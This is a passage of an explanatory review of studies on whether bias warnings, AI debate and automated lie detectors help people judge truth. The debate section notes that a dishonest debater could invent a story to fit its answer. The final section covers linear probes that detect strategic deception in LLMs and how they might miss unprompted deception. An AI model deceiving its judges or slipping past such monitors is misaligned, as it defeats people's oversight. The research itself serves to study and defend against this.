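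The experiments by Lu, Tormala and Duhachek offer some support for this idea. People were more open to AI arguments partly because they thought AI had no intention of persuading them. But they also thought it was less biased and better informed, and each belief made them more willing to engage with its arguments. The researchers measured openness to an opposing view, which is often a good thing, and did not ask whether people suspected the source of lying. Tormala notes that the results don't depend on whether the information is accurate.

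The sunscreen experiment is weak evidence against the idea. People trusted the scientist more than the chatbot, but they may have valued the scientist's expertise, and a scientist has little obvious reason to lie about sunscreen. A salesperson for a sunscreen company would have been a better comparison.

None of these studies directly shows that seeing AI as a tool without motives makes people slower to suspect it. Kneer's participants judged deception described to them. Zhan and colleagues surveyed users who had already noticed false answers, and did not compare AI with human sources. Gallegos and colleagues compared AI and human labels, but on accurate messages that gave readers little reason to suspect a lie.

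People can also suspect the humans behind a machine without thinking that the machine wants anything. Students in Jones and colleagues' study seem to have done this when feedback showed that an LLM kept getting answers wrong.

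## Do warnings, debate and automated lie detectors help people judge better?

An aid improves people's judgement only if it reduces their belief in false claims more than their belief in true ones, so researchers have to test it on both.

### Warning people that a chatbot is biased

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested warnings on 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

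Before the conversation, one group saw no message and another read a general notice that AI systems may be biased. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. A fourth read the same message along with facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to that party. This group also saw a photograph of him with one of the party's leading politicians.

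| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Cut in persuasion (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| General notice about bias | About the same | None detected |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, with facts about Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The strongest message also lowered the share of people who gave up their misconception completely, from 34% to 22%.

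ChatGPT always argued for the economists' view, so the experiment showed only the harm of a warning, which was that more people kept a mistaken belief. It didn't test whether a warning protects people from false claims. Suppose a chatbot would change 100 people's minds without a warning, 90 of them for the better, and a warning cuts persuasion by 28% whether the chatbot is right or wrong. The warning would then prevent about 3 people from being misled and 25 from being corrected.

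A warning might work better if it made people examine arguments more closely. People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued back more, and they were not reliably more dismissive. Arguing back could expose a false claim, but in this experiment it mostly helped people keep their own views. The message was about party politics, so a warning that a chatbot may be lying could have a different effect.

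The general notice told people to treat AI systems as helpful tools rather than final authorities, like the disclaimers many chatbots display. It had no detectable effect on persuasion. Feedback is more selective than either kind of warning. When Jones and colleagues told people the right answers, people relied less on an advisor with a bad record but no less on one with a good record.

### Two AI systems arguing opposite sides

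In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge picks one. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, hoping that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. A dishonest debater would have to keep a false story consistent while an equally capable opponent looks for flaws in it. Being suspicious of everything doesn't help the judge, because one of the two answers is right.

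In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Over three rounds, one model defended the right answer and the other defended a tempting wrong one. Both could quote the story, and software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. For comparison, judges heard from a single adviser, which defended the wrong answer half the time. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% with no help. People who can read the whole story score about 89%.

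Two newer experiments did not use a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and chose 68 participants who either accepted the scientific consensus on the disease or were sceptical of it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft.

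| | Single adviser: accuracy before and after | Debate: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

(In the top row, "before" is the accuracy of people who had no help. In the others, it is the accuracy of the participants' own first answers.)

On COVID-19 claims, debate helped people who accepted the scientific consensus keep their right answers without making them less likely to correct their wrong ones. Those who heard a single adviser abandoned 36% of their right answers, compared with 13% after a debate. They corrected about the same share of their wrong answers in both cases (42% and 43%). Among sceptics, debate had no reliable advantage over a single adviser.

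A single adviser looks bad in these experiments partly because it argues for the wrong answer about half the time. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, people's accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability p, they would do better with it than with a debate when

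0.84p + 0.37(1 − p) > 0.70

which means when p is above about 0.7. Someone with an honest chatbot that is usually right may therefore gain more from asking it directly than from hearing both sides. Debate is more useful when the adviser may be dishonest or the question is one that it often gets wrong.

The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than the increase from 41% to 58% suggests. The debate group's first answers were worse than guessing, so guessing again would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Judging by the percentages, the group had 92 people, which is too few to show that 58% is better than chance. The final gap between the debate and single-adviser groups could also be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting judges discuss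 the debate with one another made no further difference.

Debate may have worked best with the science-fiction stories because judges could trust the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that fits its answer, and the judge would have no way to find out.

People may also ignore a debate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked facts with several kinds of AI help. Showing people the AI's full answer made them rely on it too much. Showing them two contrasting answers seemed to prevent this, but they then did only as well as people without help, whether the AI was right or wrong.

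All these debaters were also following instructions to defend an assigned answer. Khan and colleagues note that their models had training that tends to make models honest, and that debate might not work as well with models inclined to deceive.

### Software that calls a person a liar

Automated lie detectors look for patterns in what people write or say. A verdict of "this is a lie" is itself a claim by an AI system and may be wrong, so the user also has to decide whether to trust the detector.

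von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the weekend. Writers could earn £2 if someone believed the false one. The researchers trained a language model on 1,536 of these statements, testing it each time on statements it had not seen. It was right 67% of the time. It caught 81% of the lies but also called 47% of the true statements lies.

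Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each, earning 50 pence if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that accusing a writer could cost that person money. One group had no detector, another always saw its verdict, and a third could buy the verdict for 5 pence. The table gives the share of lies and true statements that each group called lies, calculated from the published accusation rates:

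| | No detector | Verdict shown to everyone | Verdict for sale | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies | 16% | 37% | 33% | 81% |
| True statements called lies | 23% | 24% | 31% | 47% |
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 56% | 51% | 67% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.26 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

When everyone saw the detector's verdict, people made more accusations, but nearly all the extra accusations were correct. The detector made people better at telling lies from truths, not just more suspicious. The group with no detector did unusually badly, which may exaggerate the improvement. But the improvement looks about the same when compared with a fourth group, whose members could ask for a verdict but never received one. That group judged 22% of lies and 25% of true statements to be lies.

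Only 31% of people offered the detector's verdict for a fee bought it, although the instructions said that the detector was better than people on average. Anyone who bought the verdict and followed it could expect to earn about 28 pence after the fee, compared with about 23 pence for people with no detector. Buyers were more likely to think that the detector would do better than they would.

People who had not asked for a verdict followed 87% of "true" verdicts but only 40% of "lie" verdicts, which fits the general reluctance to accuse others. People who bought a verdict followed 94% of "true" verdicts and 85% of "lie" verdicts. They may have been readier to believe the detector, or have felt that the machine was responsible for the accusation. They don't seem to have been unusually suspicious to begin with, because people who asked for a verdict but didn't get one were not reliably more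 likely to accuse the writer.

Following the detector would produce many more false accusations when fewer people lie. Suppose only 10 of 100 statements are lies. The detector would flag about 8 of the lies and 42 of the 90 true statements, so only 16% of its accusations would be correct. People who hesitate to act on a "lie" verdict judge less accurately when half of all statements are lies, but hesitating would be sensible in most ordinary conversations.

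### When people overrule an accurate detector

A detector's output can also include a confidence rating. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested how people respond to these ratings. They showed 373 people written accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines. Each account came with an AI system's rating from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and people then rated the account on the same scale. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers set its ratings to be right 89% of the time for some people and 54% for others.

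The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which works like the discrimination score for readers of chatbot answers. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Suppose two true accounts get ratings of +30 and +10, and two lies get +20 and −40. There are four ways to pair a true account with a lie, and the true account has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. (The name comes from a graph that plots the share of lies caught against the share of truths wrongly called lies, as the judge becomes readier to call a statement a lie.)

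| | AI right 89% of the time | AI right 54% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the AI alone | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| AUC of people who saw its ratings | 0.76 | 0.57 |

People with the accurate AI did much better than people with the poor one, but they would have done better still by copying its ratings. In an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues describe, software alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

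Loconte and colleagues found that people mostly resisted the AI's accusations of lying. When the accurate AI labelled an account a lie, people rated it an average of 17 points more truthful than the AI did. When it labelled an account true, they rated it only 3 points less truthful. The more confident the accusation, the further people's ratings were from the AI's. The researchers had expected people's ratings to be closer to an accurate AI's when it was more confident.

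Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Someone who always answered 0 would be 5 points away from an accusation at −5 and 45 points away from one at −45, even with no special distrust of confident accusations. A general lean towards "true" can't explain the lower AUC, because moving every rating 20 points towards "true" would have left their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. People must have overruled the AI more on some accounts than on others, in ways that did not match the truth. The study doesn't show how much of the loss came from rejecting accusations and how much from doubting accounts that the AI had called true.

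The researchers also assigned the AI's confidence at random, so its most confident accusations were no more likely to be right than its most hesitant ones. If a real detector's confidence were informative, people who rejected its most confident accusations would lose even more accuracy.

### Telling people how good the detector is

To know how much weight to give a detector's verdict, people need to know how often it is right. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether telling them this helps. Participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI system's guesses and could switch to them.

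The guesses came from GPT-4, which was right 56% of the time over 132 transcripts. The researchers chose which transcripts to show so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. They told half the participants how many the AI had got right, but not which ones.

| | AI right on 1 of 5 | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's guess, record hidden | 22% | 24% | 25% |
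| Switched to the AI's guess, record shown | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| Change in accuracy, record hidden | −5 points | −2 points | +10 points |
| Change in accuracy, record shown | 0 points | +2 points | +10 points |

When the record was hidden, people switched about equally often whatever the AI's quality, and the worst adviser made them less accurate than they had been alone. Showing the record prevented this loss. It made no difference with the best adviser, because people already expected the AI to be right about three times in five. Disclosure therefore helped by correcting expectations that were too high, and didn't make people distrust a good adviser. (The changes of 2 points or less could be due to chance.)

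Participants who knew about the AI's poor record could have made better use of that information. Random guessing among three contestants is right a third of the time, but the AI was right only a fifth of the time, so its guesses were useful for ruling contestants out. Always choosing at random between the two contestants the AI didn't pick would have been right 40% of the time. These participants still switched to the AI's guess on 14% of transcripts, and were right only 25% of the time.

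Participants also had unusually good information. They learned how well the AI had done on the same transcripts they saw, whereas a real user would at best learn how well a detector did on someone else's test, and those results may not carry over to the statements the user wants to check. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which automated detectors were 60% to 90% accurate but had limited success when researchers applied them to a different kind of statement. Bhattacharya and colleagues also point out that someone who wants to spread lies could deliberately offer people a bad detector and keep its record secret.

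### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

Developers can inspect an LLM's internal activity in a way they can't inspect a person's thoughts, by recording the long lists of numbers the model produces as it writes. Researchers fit a simple formula, called a linear probe, to distinguish the numbers recorded during honest answers from those recorded during dishonest ones. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on their test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught at least 95% of deceptive answers. They still considered this too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

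Even a detector this good would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, and a probe caught 97% of deceptive answers but also flagged 1% of honest ones, only about 9% of the flagged answers would be deceptive.

High scores on a test set are also hard to interpret. To train or test a probe, researchers need answers they know are deceptive, but a model that gives a false answer may only be playing a role. If all the dishonest examples came from prompts that told the model to lie, the probe might learn to recognise the instruction and miss a model that deceives without being told to.

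There seems to be no published experiment in which ordinary users saw the output of such a probe. They might respond to it differently than to accusations against people. Calling a chatbot a liar doesn't reduce anyone's bonus or damage anyone's reputation, so users may be more willing to believe the accusation, including when it is false.
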